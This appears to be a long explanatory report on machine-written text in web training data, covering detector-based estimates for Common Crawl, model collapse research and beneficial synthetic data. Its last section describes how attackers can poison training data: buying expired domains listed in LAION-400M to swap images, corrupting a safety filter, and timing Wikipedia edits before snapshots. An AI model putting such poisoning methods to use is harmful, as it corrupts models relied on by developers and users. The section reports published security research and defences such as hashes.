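The share of pages that a detector flags includes false alarms and leaves out the machine-written pages it misses. If *s* is the true share of machine-written pages, then

flagged = TPR × *s* + FPR × (1 − *s*)

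where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Solving for *s* gives

*s* = (flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For example, Open Pangram flagged 1.09% of Pew's .com pages for the first half of 2021, before ChatGPT. Almost all of these must have been false alarms, so 1.09% can serve as the false positive rate. For the first half of 2026, it flagged 9.35%. With an assumed true positive rate of 90%, the corrected machine-written share is (9.35 − 1.09) / (90 − 1.09), or about 9.3%.

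The correction barely changes the estimate for .com pages because the false alarms and missed pages nearly cancel. The detector flagged about 3,840 of the 41,116 .com pages in the sample. By this calculation, about 410 of those were false alarms, and the detector missed about 380 machine-written pages. Using the 72% true positive rate that Visokay and colleagues measured at their own cut-off would raise the corrected share to 11.6%. The assumed true positive rate therefore affects the .com estimate more than the false positive rate does.

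By contrast, roughly half of the .gov pages flagged in early 2026 would be false alarms. Open Pangram flagged 0.41% of .gov pages in early 2021 and 0.76% in early 2026, from which the same formula gives a machine-written share of about 0.4%. But Pew's 2026 sample had only 669 .gov pages, so 0.76% is about five pages, and the 2021 rate rests on about two. With three flagged pages instead of five, the corrected share would be almost zero, and with eight it would be 0.9%. Pew's figures for .gov also appear to fall, from 1.72% in late 2024 to 0.76%, but that is a change from about nine pages to five and could easily be chance.

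The formula also assumes that the false positive rate stays the same. That rate would change if people began to write more like chatbots or if the kinds of pages in the crawl changed.

### A higher estimate from the same archive

Visokay and colleagues applied a more elaborate version of this correction to all Common Crawl releases from January 2019 to August 2026. They measured false alarms separately for different kinds of page using the 30 crawls from before 2022, and measured misses using collections of known machine text. They then used a statistical model to combine these rates with the detectors' results. The estimated share of machine-written or machine-edited pages in August 2026 was about 24%, with a 95% range of 22.9% to 24.4%. The estimate was 32.8% for pages only in English, 29.5% for .com pages and 5.8% for .gov pages.

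These figures are much higher than Pew's, although both studies drew on Common Crawl and relied mainly on the same detector. Part of the gap comes from the denominator, because Visokay and colleagues counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, about 58% of all captures. If the other pages contained no machine text, their 32.8% would be about 19% of all English-only pages, or 16% if one includes pages that mix English with another language. Correcting Pew's 10% for a false positive rate of 1% and a true positive rate of 72% raises it to about 13%.

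The rest of the gap may come from how each team used the detector. Pew gave it the page's whole body text, which can include menus and footers, while Visokay and colleagues first extracted the main text. They also chose a different cut-off, and their version wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, compared with 1% for Pew's. A detector that raises more false alarms usually also catches more machine text. If Pew's version caught only about half of the machine-written pages, the two estimates would agree. But Pew also ran 62,370 pages through Pangram's commercial detector and got similar overall shares, which makes such a low detection rate less likely unless menus and footers caused both detectors to miss machine-written text.

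The narrow range around 24% is also valid only if the model's assumptions hold. None of the sampled web pages are known to be machine-written, so the sample can't show how much machine text Open Pangram catches on real pages. If it catches more there than on the test collections, the true share is lower than the model's estimate. Binoculars, the second detector, could not settle this because, by the model's estimate, it was barely better than chance on real web pages. The model also estimates that about 2% of pages were already machine-written in December 2021, but the true figure was probably close to zero. For .gov, this early estimate makes up 1.8 of the 5.8 percentage points. The overall increase since then, about 22 percentage points, is probably more reliable than the 24% estimate.

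According to the same model, the machine-written share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has risen by 8.1 points a year since. Graphite found that the share among new articles has levelled off, but an archive's overall share keeps rising as long as new pages contain more machine text than old ones. A steady share among new articles would not by itself make the rise faster. However, most of the growth occurred on sites that few others link to, such as those of small businesses and local organisations, and many of their pages are not articles.

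### From a share to a filter

The formula gives the number of false alarms among Pew's flagged .com pages but does not identify them. Estimating the share of machine-written pages is therefore easier than filtering them out. A known error rate can be used to correct an estimate over thousands of pages, but it does not show which of a filter's decisions about individual pages are wrong. Researchers can also estimate a share without judging any document. Visokay and colleagues note that researchers have used changes in word frequencies across a whole collection of scientific abstracts to infer how much of the text language models had modified.

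Judging single texts also affects their authors. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing placed its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denies using AI. When a training corpus is filtered, nobody accuses an author, but wrongly flagged texts are removed without anyone noticing.

Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 328 of every 1,000 English-only pages are machine-written. With the true positive rate of 72% and false positive rate of 4.5% that they measured, a filter would delete roughly 236 of these pages and 30 human-written ones. Most developers would probably accept that loss of human text, but machine text would still make up about one eighth of the remaining pages.

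The detector wrongly flagged 28.5% of human-written pages that combine English with another language. Nobody measured how much machine text it catches on such pages, but if it catches the same 72%, a filter would delete 145 machine-written pages and 227 human-written ones out of every 1,000 pages. In tests on texts in languages other than English, the detector caught only 36% of the machine-written ones, so a filter would miss nearly two thirds of the machine-written pages in those languages.

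Visokay and colleagues set the English cut-off so that the detector would wrongly flag 1% of human texts in a test collection, but on real pages the rate was several times higher. False alarms also clustered within websites, probably because the detector reacted to a site's template. A filter can therefore remove most of a human-written site, including information found nowhere else, while hardly affecting others.

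A developer could instead favour well-connected websites rather than judge individual pages. The estimated share of machine text was 11.6% on the most linked-to domains and 27.5% on the least linked-to. But the two least linked-to groups of domains hold 70.5% of the pages with enough text, including the websites of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a Zurich city council. Removing these groups would lose far more human text than machine text.

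He and Govindan reduced the errors by judging each website on 15 pages. They calculated a Binoculars score for each page and gave a simple classifier nine numbers describing the distribution of the scores. They tested the system on 10,000 sites from 2014 and on machine-written versions of 1,172 of them, made by replacing the main text of every sampled page. With one page per site, the system missed 15.2% of the machine-written sites and wrongly flagged 0.70% of the human ones. With 15 pages, these rates fell to 1.5% and 0.12%.

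The method has two limits besides the newest chatbots. Only about a fifth of the pages in the recent sample had enough original English prose to judge, and two thirds of the sites with any such pages had fewer than 15 of them. The method also gives each site a single label, so it cannot remove a few machine-written pages from a mostly human-written site.

The quality filters that developers already use don't solve the problem. Before scoring pages, He and Govindan applied the quality filter of Dolma, an open collection of training text. The filter removes repetitive pages, pages with too few common English words and other material that isn't prose. Every page on the 8,526 recent Common Crawl sites that they classified as machine-written had passed it, which is expected because chatbots write fluent prose. Hidden marks would be easier to detect, but only in text from generators that add them.

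Price is another obstacle. He and Govindan classified 100,000 sites with Binoculars for about $300 and estimate that Pangram's commercial detector would cost more than $100,000. At 15 pages per site, classifying the 2.16 billion pages in Common Crawl's October 2026 release would cost about $430,000 with Binoculars and $144 million with Pangram. A large developer could no doubt negotiate a discount or train its own classifier. At this scale, most other users can afford only the detectors that miss the newest models.

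### Scoring a whole corpus

A developer may only need to know whether a batch of text contains too much machine writing to include. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score for screening text before training. The aim is to avoid model collapse, the loss of accuracy or variety in models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models.

Their method measures the variety of a text's vocabulary, how quickly the frequency of word sequences falls off from common to rare, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. Machine text should have less variety, fewer rare sequences and less disagreement. The program averages these measurements over the batch and compares them with text from before the spread of generative AI:

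score = √((*f* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*))

Here *f* contains the batch's three measurements, *μ* contains their averages, and *Σ* describes how they vary, individually and together, with both *μ* and *Σ* calculated from the older text. The score measures how far the batch is from typical older text, giving more weight to differences that are rare in that text.

Both tests of the score were very small. In the first, the researchers built 36 batches of 20 short documents from handwritten sentences and repetitive templates. The score ranked the batches by their proportion of template text with a rank correlation of 0.930, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Vocabulary variety alone did better, at 0.969, but repetitive templates are easy to detect, and the full score might do better on fluent chatbot text. The second test used text from four small language models, with 12 human and 12 generated documents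 per model, and the AUROC ranged from 0.806 to 0.972.

Legal contracts, clinical notes and encyclopedia articles are more repetitive than other human writing. When the researchers set the program's threshold using the same 15 documents that defined normal text, it wrongly flagged 21.1% of documents in each of these fields as machine-written, against a target of 5%. When they used 100 separate documents instead, the rate fell to 4.4%. Most of the documents were made from templates to imitate real contracts and notes, so this test can't show how the method performs on real ones. It does suggest that the threshold should be set on a separate sample of human text of the same kind.

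Myakala and colleagues also tried to show that removing suspicious text helps a model. They mixed eight invented facts into a small batch in which 70% of the text was synthetic, then trained a small model after deleting different amounts of the highest-scoring text. The model learned all or nearly all of the facts even when they deleted nothing, so filtering had little room to improve recall. When they deleted 75%, recall fell from 100% to 75% in one version and from 87.5% to 62.5% in the other, because the filter had begun to remove documents containing the facts.

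They have not compared the score with Binoculars or another existing detector applied to a whole batch. A more basic problem is that the score measures any difference from older text, so it could rise without any increase in machine text if a new crawl contained more shopping pages or more writing by non-native speakers.

### Text from before November 2022

The simplest way to avoid chatbot text is to use archives from before ChatGPT's release. Visokay and colleagues provide good evidence that this works. They ran 20,100 pages from crawls made before 2022 through Pangram's commercial detector, and it flagged two. Some text from earlier language models reached the web, but apparently not much. Visokay and colleagues set their cutoff at the start of 2022 because the models behind the first ChatGPT entered circulation that year, before the chatbot itself.

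The limit has to apply to the date an archive captured the page, because site owners can change publication dates and most pages have none. A website's age can't be used instead. Of the machine-written sites that He and Govindan found through Bing, 67.6% already had a page in the Internet Archive before 2023. CGS.org belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies in 1997 and later hosted generic blog posts on subjects from weather to tattoos. Other sites kept their subject and even the same author name while the writing changed.

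Each of Common Crawl's releases from 2019 to 2021 contains more than a billion pages with enough text to analyse, although many pages appear in several releases. A developer can also keep a page from a new crawl if an old crawl contains the same text.

A model trained only on an old archive would have no information about later elections, discoveries or software, and the gap grows every year. Developers who need recent text could limit it to subjects that have changed, or to publishers whose working methods they know, and take the rest from older crawls. They would then have less text to check, but those publishers may use AI too. Visokay's team cites an audit that detected AI use in about 9% of 186,000 American newspaper articles published in summer 2025.

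A 2022 cut-off also removes only the synthetic text that chatbots have added since then. He and Govindan point to research showing that much of the web in less widely used languages is machine-translated, and some of that text is older than ChatGPT. The date helps little with other kinds of data. For example, the invented sailing boats entered ship-tracking records in 2019 and 2020.

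## What does unlabelled synthetic data do to a model trained on it?

Filters leave some synthetic content in a dataset, so developers need to know how much harm it can do. When each model is trained only on the output of earlier models, the output becomes less varied with each generation, and rare events disappear first. Researchers call this *model collapse*, though they also use the term for several other problems. In theory and in small experiments, much less variety is lost if the original observations stay in the training data. But keeping them does not stop a model from learning a specific false claim.

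### A normal distribution refitted to its own samples

Suppose the daily maximum temperatures at a weather station in July follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 25 °C and a standard deviation of 4 °C. A simple model of these temperatures consists of two numbers, the mean *μ* and the variance *σ*² (the square of the standard deviation). The first model estimates both from *n* real readings and generates *n* artificial ones. A second model estimates its own mean and variance from those artificial readings and generates *n* more for a third model, and so on.

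The maximum-likelihood estimate, the one that makes the readings most probable, takes the variance to be the average squared distance of the readings from their own mean *x̄*. That mean lies in the middle of whichever readings happened to be drawn, so they are closer to it, on average, than to the true mean:

(1/*n*) Σ (*xᵢ* − *x̄*)² = (1/*n*) Σ (*xᵢ* − *μ*)² − (*x̄* − *μ*)²

The first term on the right has an expected value of *σ*², and the second has an expected value of *σ*²/*n*. Each generation therefore multiplies the expected variance by (1 − 1/*n*), and after *t* generations it is

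*σ*² (1 − 1/*n*)^*t*

With 100 readings per generation, the variance falls by 1% each time. After 100 generations, about 37% of the original variance remains, and the standard deviation has fallen from 4 °C to about 2.4 °C. The 37% is an average over many chains of models. Most chains keep less, because a few high-variance chains raise the average. The median chain keeps about 13%.

The mean also drifts, because each new mean differs from the previous one by a random amount. Over 100 generations the average squared drift reaches 63% of the original variance, which equals the variance the distribution has lost. In the example, the typical drift is about 3.2 °C. Temperatures generated by a late model therefore vary too little and are probably centred on the wrong value.

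Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* removes the 1% bias and keeps the expected variance at *σ*², but the median chain's variance still shrinks to about 36% of *σ*² after 100 generations. In each generation, chance multiplies the variance by a factor slightly above or below 1, and a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves only 99% of the original variance. The average stays at *σ*² because a few chains have very large variances. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, reports that the variance goes to zero unless the number of samples grows faster than linearly with the number of generations.

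### Why rare events go first

At the original station, a July day above 37 °C occurs about once in 740 days. If the standard deviation falls to 2.4 °C and the mean stays at 25 °C, such days become nearly 4,000 times rarer under the model, occurring once in 2.8 million days. Days above 29 °C become only about three times rarer, falling from 16% of the total to 5%.

A model that copies the frequencies in its sample loses rare events more directly. An event with a probability of one in 1,000 has a 90% chance of being absent from 100 readings. If it is absent, the model gives it a probability of zero, and no later generation can bring it back. If it does appear, the model gives it a probability of at least 1%, or ten times the true value, though later samples can correct that error.

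Rare items can be lost even when a dataset is large. An item that occurs once in a dataset has about a 37% chance of being absent from a random resample of the same size, whether the dataset holds a thousand items or a trillion. Language models generalise instead of copying frequencies, so this figure does not apply to them directly, but they also have little to learn from when something is mentioned only once.

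This matters for observational data because people often collect it to record rare events, such as a heatwave or a species far outside its usual range. A model that has lost these rare cases can still do well in tests, since nearly all test cases are ordinary. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025), an essay on what model collapse means, therefore distinguishes a model's average error on all real data from its error on rare cases, which can get worse while the average stays the same. A program that screens incoming readings with a model that has lost rare cases might reject a genuine 37 °C as implausible.

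### The result that caused alarm

Shumailov and colleagues made model collapse widely known with a paper in *Nature* in 2024, after a preprint in 2023. According to Ott, they demonstrated it in language models and two other kinds of generative model. They distinguished an early stage, in which a model loses rare events, from a late stage, in which its output no longer resembles the original data. They also named two sources of error besides small samples: models too simple to represent the data, and biases in the training method. The temperature example has neither, so real models could lose information faster than in that example.

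The preprint's language experiment started with OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, trained further on Wikipedia text. Later generations were trained on the output of earlier ones. The researchers measured *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between when it predicts real text (lower is better). Schaeffer and colleagues report that perplexity first rose and then levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model, so the later models were clearly worse but not useless. Later generations also began to produce text that the first model would never have written.

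Press reports went further, with *Scientific American* writing that AI-generated text "even in small quantities, eventually becomes poisonous" to a model trained on it. The model generations in question were trained on purely synthetic text, so their results provide little evidence about the effect of small quantities.

### Replacing data and accumulating it

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues question the assumption that each generation's output replaces all earlier data. They argue that data are more likely to accumulate, because old web pages mostly stay available when new ones appear.

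They compared the two cases in a linear model, which predicts a number by multiplying each of *d* inputs by a weight and adding the results. The true weights produce the first *T* examples, with random noise of variance *σ*² added to each answer. The first model estimates the weights from these examples and then answers the same questions itself. With fresh noise added, its answers become the next batch of training data. If each batch replaces the previous one, the expected squared error after *n* generations is

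*σ*²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1) × *n*

a result that Dohmatob and colleagues had already derived. If all batches accumulate, it is

*σ*²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

The fraction at the front is the error of the first model, which was trained only on real data. When each batch replaces the last, every generation adds its full noise to the error from earlier generations. When batches accumulate, batch *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the data, so its noise moves the weights 1/*i* as much and adds 1/*i*² as much to the squared error. The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645.

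The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's error. The last row comes from ordinary statistics, on the assumption that every new batch is real.

| Training data | After 10 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Newest synthetic batch only | 10 | 100 |
| Newest model's output only, in a batch that grows each generation | About 2.9 | About 5.2 |
| The real batch and all synthetic batches | 1.55 | 1.63 |
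| A new real batch each generation, all kept | About 0.1 | About 0.01 |

Accumulation stops the error from growing without limit, but the tenth model is still 55% worse than if it had been trained without the nine synthetic batches, and about fifteen times worse than if those batches had been real.

The proof assumes batches of equal size, uncorrelated inputs with equal variance, and the same inputs in every generation. Ott drops the last assumption and finds that the error stays bounded even when each generation gets fresh inputs. The proof also assumes that the synthetic answers contain random noise but no systematic distortion. This is less realistic, since chatbots have persistent biases such as favouring likely words, and it is harder to remove. The real data must also stay in the training set, which isn't guaranteed if developers discard old pages or train on a sample of what has accumulated.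 Schaeffer and colleagues report that error seems to stabilise when models train on such a sample, but nobody had proved it.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also tested real generative models. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Error on held-out stories rose with each generation when new stories replaced the old ones, and stayed level or fell when they accumulated. The researchers checked that this was not just an effect of having more data, by giving models in the replacement condition equally large synthetic datasets. Those models still got worse, but more slowly. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data in this experiment were already synthetic. That doesn't affect the comparison, but children's stories from a chatbot probably have fewer rare features to lose than human writing.)

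For an image generator trained on faces, accumulation slowed the rise in error but didn't stop it. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but the model no longer seemed to generate glasses and accessories. It lost these rare features, as expected from the temperature example, even though all the real photographs were still in the training set.

### Can a tiny synthetic share do harm?

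Dohmatob and colleagues replied in *Strong Model Collapse*. Ott summarises their result as a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. Schaeffer and colleagues quote them as saying that collapse generally persists when developers mix real and synthetic data, unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero.

This sounds incompatible with the bound of 1.645, but a simple average shows how both can be true. (It is an illustration, much simpler than the regression model that Dohmatob and colleagues studied.) Suppose a share *p* of *N* temperature readings comes from a simulator that is wrong by *b* degrees on average. The expected squared error of the overall average is then about

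*σ*²/*N* + *p*²*b*²

More data reduces the first term but not the second. If 0.1% of the readings are synthetic and the simulator is 4 °C too warm, an error of 0.004 °C remains in the average however much data is added. That is too small to matter for most purposes, and more data hardly helps beyond about a million readings. If 10% of the readings are synthetic, the remaining error is 0.4 °C, and more data hardly helps beyond about 100 readings.

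So a proof that a small share of synthetic data halts progress doesn't by itself show serious damage. The error at which progress stops also matters, and it depends on how much the synthetic data differ from the real data. But even a limit at a low error could be expensive for a developer who spends heavily on ever larger datasets.

Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, measured how different shares of synthetic text affect GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. In each generation, Wang trained a fresh copy of GPT-2 on 2,000 texts, a fixed share of them written by the previous generation and the rest newly drawn from Wikipedia. The table shows how far perplexity on real text rose above that of a control trained only on real text. The control's perplexity stayed at about 33.5.

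| Synthetic share | Increase after 1 generation | Increase after 7 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| 50% | 1.87 | 2.44 |
| 75% | 3.68 | 5.08 |
| 100% | 15.49 | 93.45 |

When 25% of the training text was synthetic, most of the damage occurred in the first generation, and perplexity ended up less than 3% above the control. When all of it was synthetic, perplexity nearly quadrupled. The experiment used a very small model and only three runs per condition, but the results fit the theory that including real text in every generation prevents most of the growth in perplexity.

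### Eight meanings of one term

Researchers disagree about model collapse partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers and found eight definitions, some explicit and some implied by the interpretation of results.

| Name | A model has collapsed if |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic increase in error | Its average error on real data rises rapidly and severely |
| Any increase in error | Its error is higher than with real data alone |
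| Diverging error | Error grows without limit over the generations |
| Collapsing variance | Variety shrinks towards zero |
| Changed scaling law | More data no longer reduces error as much as real data would |
| Lost or merged modes | Whole groups of real cases disappear or blend together |
| Lost tails | Rare cases disappear |
| Hallucinated data | It produces things that do not occur in the real data |

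The linear model with accumulating data has collapsed under the second definition, because its error is up to 64% higher than with the real batch alone, and under the fifth, because additional batches bring no improvement. It has not collapsed under the third. Researchers also disagreed about whether an image generator trained by Alemohammad and colleagues had collapsed. Its error doubled by the fifth generation and then stayed level, which they called collapse and Gerstgrasser and colleagues took as evidence against collapse.

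A definition based on an average can also hide the typical result. Shumailov and colleagues proved that when a normal distribution is repeatedly refitted using the unbiased variance estimate, its expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this growth comes entirely from the drifting mean, not from the shrinking variance. Ott reports that in almost every chain the distance settles at a finite value, because the mean stops moving once the variance is close to zero. The average keeps growing only because of a few extreme chains.

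Schaeffer and colleagues expect that error will not rise catastrophically in models trained on accumulating web data. They do expect some rare cases to be lost, but don't know how many or how quickly. Two of them also worked on the accumulation paper, so they are partly defending their own result. They estimate from another simple model that developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse, in which only one possible output remains. That may be true, but the loss of rare cases can begin in the first generation.

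### Learning when nobody knows which examples are real

In most of this theory, the developer can choose what to do with synthetic data. When training data is contaminated, the developer cannot tell which examples are synthetic. Amin, Bie and colleagues at Google Research studied this case in *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026). In their setup, a share *α* of the new examples in each round comes from the learner's previous model, and the rest comes from the world.

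They first considered a learner that estimates an average by pooling everything it has seen. If *α* is at most one half, the squared error falls roughly in proportion to 1/*t* after *t* rounds, as it would with purely real data, though the error may be larger by a constant factor. Above one half, it falls roughly in proportion to 1/*t*^(2(1 − *α*)). If 75% of new examples are synthetic, reducing the error tenfold takes about 100 times as many rounds, compared with ten times as many for purely real data. At 90%, it takes about 100,000 times as many. If everything after the first round is synthetic, the learner does better by using only the first round, but that requires knowing which round was real.

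A classifier can go wrong permanently. In the example Amin and colleagues use for their proof, one kind of case is so rare that the first batch of *n* examples contains, on average, just one. For large *n*, the batch has about a 37% chance of containing none, and the model then has to guess the label. If it guesses wrong, each later example of this case has the model's wrong label with probability *α* and the true label otherwise. A learner that picks whichever rule fits most of the data will keep the wrong label as long as wrong labels are in the majority.

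If *α* is above one half, wrong labels can stay in the majority forever. The chance that they hold the majority from the first new example onwards is 2*α* − 1, which is 50% when *α* is 75%. More data does not help in such a run, because the model keeps producing examples that reinforce its mistake.

Other learning methods avoid this problem. One occasionally releases a model that answers at random, then learns only from the examples collected after those releases. Random answers favour no particular mistake, so the learner can eventually recover the true labels. A faster method compares each label with what the learner's previous model would have predicted. Any label that differs must have come from the real world, so the learner can use it to find where that model was wrong.

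Both methods show that learning remains possible, but neither would work for cleaning web data. The slower one requires a chatbot that answers at random, which nobody would release, and the faster one requires knowing *α*. The faster method also assumes that labels from the world are never wrong and that all synthetic labels come from one known model, but synthetic web pages come from many models, and people have edited some of them.

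In the classification example, the threshold of one half applies to the synthetic share among examples of the rare case. That share can exceed one half for a rare subject even though the machine-written share of Common Crawl as a whole is still below it. If a subject has three genuine pages and ten machine-written ones, 77% of the training data about it is synthetic.

### Contamination between many models

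Wang treats contamination as an epidemic that passes back and forth between datasets and models. A contaminated dataset "infects" models trained on it, and their output contaminates other datasets. Developers can filter datasets or retrain models, but both can be contaminated again. The theory gives a reproduction number

*R*₀ = √(*β*_D *β*_M / ((*γ*_D + *μ*_D)(*γ*_M + *μ*_M)))

Here *β* is the rate at which datasets (D) or models (M) become contaminated, *γ* is the rate at which developers clean or retrain them, and *μ* is the rate at which they go out of use. Contamination keeps spreading if *R*₀ is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Wang estimates *R*₀ at 1.10, 2.62 and 6.63 in optimistic, middle and pessimistic scenarios. These figures depend on rough guesses, such as the share of platforms that remove AI text, so they do not show that *R*₀ is above 1. The formula is more useful for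 showing that cleaning datasets also reduces contamination of models, and vice versa.

Wang tested whether text from several models is less harmful than text from one, since different models make different errors. The synthetic part of the training set came from one, three or five models. With no real text, perplexity rose by 87.6 with one source and by 85.6 with five, a small difference that could be chance. When half the text was real, the number of sources made no detectable difference. All the sources were copies of GPT-2, so the experiment can't show what happens when models from different companies, with different training data, contaminate each other.

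### Synthetic text that helps

Developers also add synthetic text to training data on purpose. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), most of them at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, tested this practice in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* They had a small language model rewrite web pages in various formats, then trained new models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each, half from rewritten text and half from original text. They scored the models on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, reasoning and mathematics.

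The best of four filtered web collections gave an average score of 13.77. Mixtures with pages rewritten as mathematical word problems scored 15.31, as tables 14.83, as question-and-answer lists 14.45, and as tutorials 14.30. The original pages used in these mixtures scored only 11.82 on their own. Only one of eight rewriting instructions from earlier studies beat the best web collection.

Original text remained useful. In all four formats, models trained only on rewritten pages did worse than those trained on the mixture, though by only 0.11 points for word problems. When the researchers varied the synthetic share from 10% to 90%, every mixture beat the best web collection, and shares of 60% to 80% gave the best results. Those shares are far higher than any of the estimates for Common Crawl, and the models showed no sign of collapse, but the experiment covered only one generation.

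Variety affected these results too. Qwen 3, one of the models used for rewriting, followed the instructions for word problems perfectly in a sample of 1,000. Another, SmolLM2, gave complete solutions in only 68% of its outputs, yet models trained on its text performed better. Niklaus and colleagues attribute this to Qwen 3's repetitiveness. In a larger sample, 7,619 of its 10,000 outputs began with the word "Problem". SmolLM2 had also been trained on rewriting tasks, which may explain part of its advantage.

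Some of the gain may come from practice with the test format. A model trained on millions of questions with answers should get better at answering questions even without learning more about the world. The results fit this explanation to some extent, because the synthetic formats helped most with reading comprehension and factual questions and did worse than ordinary web text on two tests of everyday common sense. The tests also don't measure the accuracy of the rewritten pages. Niklaus and colleagues note that following the format did not guarantee correct arithmetic.

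### Why selection and labels make the difference

Samples drawn from a model contain no information about the world that its training data lacked. In the temperature example, every generation after the first learns only from such samples, so it can lose information but not gain any. Rewritten web pages are different because each one starts from a published document, and the rewriting model adds information from its own, much larger training set. The pseudo-stations in Google's weather model also drew on real measurements.

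Selection can also add information. If a program checks generated solutions to math problems and keeps only the correct ones, the next model learns from the checker as well as the generator. Similarly, Niklaus and colleagues chose their formats by training models and comparing test scores, so the final dataset reflects those tests. But selection only helps with what it measures. Choosing texts that look convincing would keep convincing errors, and choosing the most typical texts would speed up the loss of rare cases.

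If synthetic texts are labelled, a developer can set their share of the training data, keep the original text alongside them, and remove them if the model gets worse. The developer can also avoid rewriting text that is already synthetic. Without labels, doing any of this requires a detector, and detectors make many mistakes.

Machine-written text that enters training data by accident is not a random sample of model output, because people usually choose and edit what they publish. This selection might remove a lot of nonsense. But the publishers of mass-produced pages probably select for search rankings and advertising income, and it is not clear how much that favours accuracy.

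### Learning specific false facts

Loss of variety affects a model's output as a whole and depends on how much of the training data is synthetic, but a model can learn a false fact from a small number of records. GPT-3 learned to complete the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" even though it occurred in very few papers. An attacker can exploit this to poison a model.

The two harms also need different remedies. More real data from any part of the web helps to preserve variety, but a million real pages about football won't correct a false statement about a rare beetle. Correcting it requires adding true statements about the beetle to the training data, or finding and removing the false one. Accumulation offers little protection if the original data contained nothing on the subject, because the data then has no true records to offset the false one.

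Such mistakes barely change average error because each one affects only a few predictions. A model could match the accumulation results on held-out text and still have learned hundreds of invented facts. Conversely, a model whose output has lost much of its variety may make fewer factual errors on common subjects because it sticks to the most likely answers.

The same text can cause both harms. The invented authors on Zenodo share a few stock names, so their names vary less than those of real scientists, and each is also a false fact about who wrote a paper. A later model trained on those records would be more likely to treat such a person as real. Amin and colleagues describe the same loop in their classification example, where a model's guess about a rare case is later used as evidence.

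### Has this happened to a deployed model?

None of these experiments examined whether accidental contamination has made a commercial chatbot worse. The collapse experiments show that a chain of models can deteriorate, but they used small networks that researchers trained for the purpose under controlled conditions.

The microscopy phrase comes closest, because models released by companies reproduced it. But it did not begin as synthetic text, and one false phrase doesn't show a general decline.

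The progress of recent models doesn't show that contamination is harmless, because developers have also increased computing power and the amount of data and improved their filters, and these gains could easily hide a loss. A fair test would be to train two models with the same method and amount of text, one on a recent crawl and the other on the same crawl with its machine-written pages replaced by human-written ones. Since nobody can identify machine-written pages reliably, a developer might instead train the second model on pages from before 2022 and leave recent events out of the test. The comparison should include rare subjects as well as average scores, because the theory predicts that losses will appear first in rare subjects.

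## How can false material be planted in training data on purpose?

Since a few records can teach a model a false fact, an attacker may not need much material. The attacker has to put it where dataset builders collect data and get it past their filters, and it then has to influence the model despite all the other training data. Experiments show that planting material can be cheap and that a few hundred documents can change a model's behaviour, but researchers have tested these steps separately. The best-known real campaign, a group of pro-Kremlin websites called the Pravda network, has got tens of thousands of pages into Common Crawl, though nobody has shown that a model learned from them.

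### Buying part of an image collection

LAION-400M and similar collections list the web addresses of pictures instead of storing the pictures, so each developer downloads them separately, sometimes years after the makers compiled the list. By then an address may lead to a different picture, because anyone can buy a domain name once its owner lets it lapse. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, called this "split-view" poisoning, because the list's makers and later users see different pictures at the same address.

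"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" reports that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, by spending $60 on expired domains that the dataset still linked to. To find out whether anyone still downloaded from such old lists of links, the researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and counted the requests, without serving any images. They identified more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned.

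The team then tested poisoned pictures on a private copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained a CLIP model on the result. In one test, they tried to make the model misclassify a particular picture, and succeeded 60% of the time. In another, they tried to make a safety filter treat a harmless picture as unsafe, and succeeded more than 90% of the time. They could not change the captions, but they could choose to replace pictures whose captions already suited their purpose.

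Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that such an attack had already happened. In CC3M, a collection of 3.3 million pictures, they found one domain whose new owner had changed the pictures and was using the domain to show advertisements. They found nothing malicious in LAION-400M, but more than four million of its domains hosted at least one changed picture, and they inspected only a few thousand.

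They proposed publishing a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes, so that developers can discard any download that doesn't match. The makers of six collections added hashes, and the team built a check into the most popular download program. However, a strict check discards a lot of data. Of the 2.9 million CC3M pictures still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched the original files, though most of the others had probably changed for harmless reasons such as resizing. A matching hash also shows only that a picture is the one the makers listed, so it can't help if the picture was fabricated from the start.

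### Editing an encyclopedia before someone copies it

Volunteers remove most vandalism from Wikipedia quickly, but developers usually train on periodic copies of the whole encyclopedia. If a false edit is on the page when Wikipedia makes the copy, it stays in the copy even after a volunteer corrects the live article.

Carlini and colleagues found the schedule for copying Wikipedia predictable enough that an attacker could have placed false edits in an estimated 6.5% of English articles. They made no edits and based the estimate on records of past edits and corrections. They acknowledge that Wikipedia would probably block an attacker long before that point, so 6.5% measures the weakness of the schedule more than the likely damage. Estimates for the languages they examined ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and most other Wikipedias were easier to poison than the English one.

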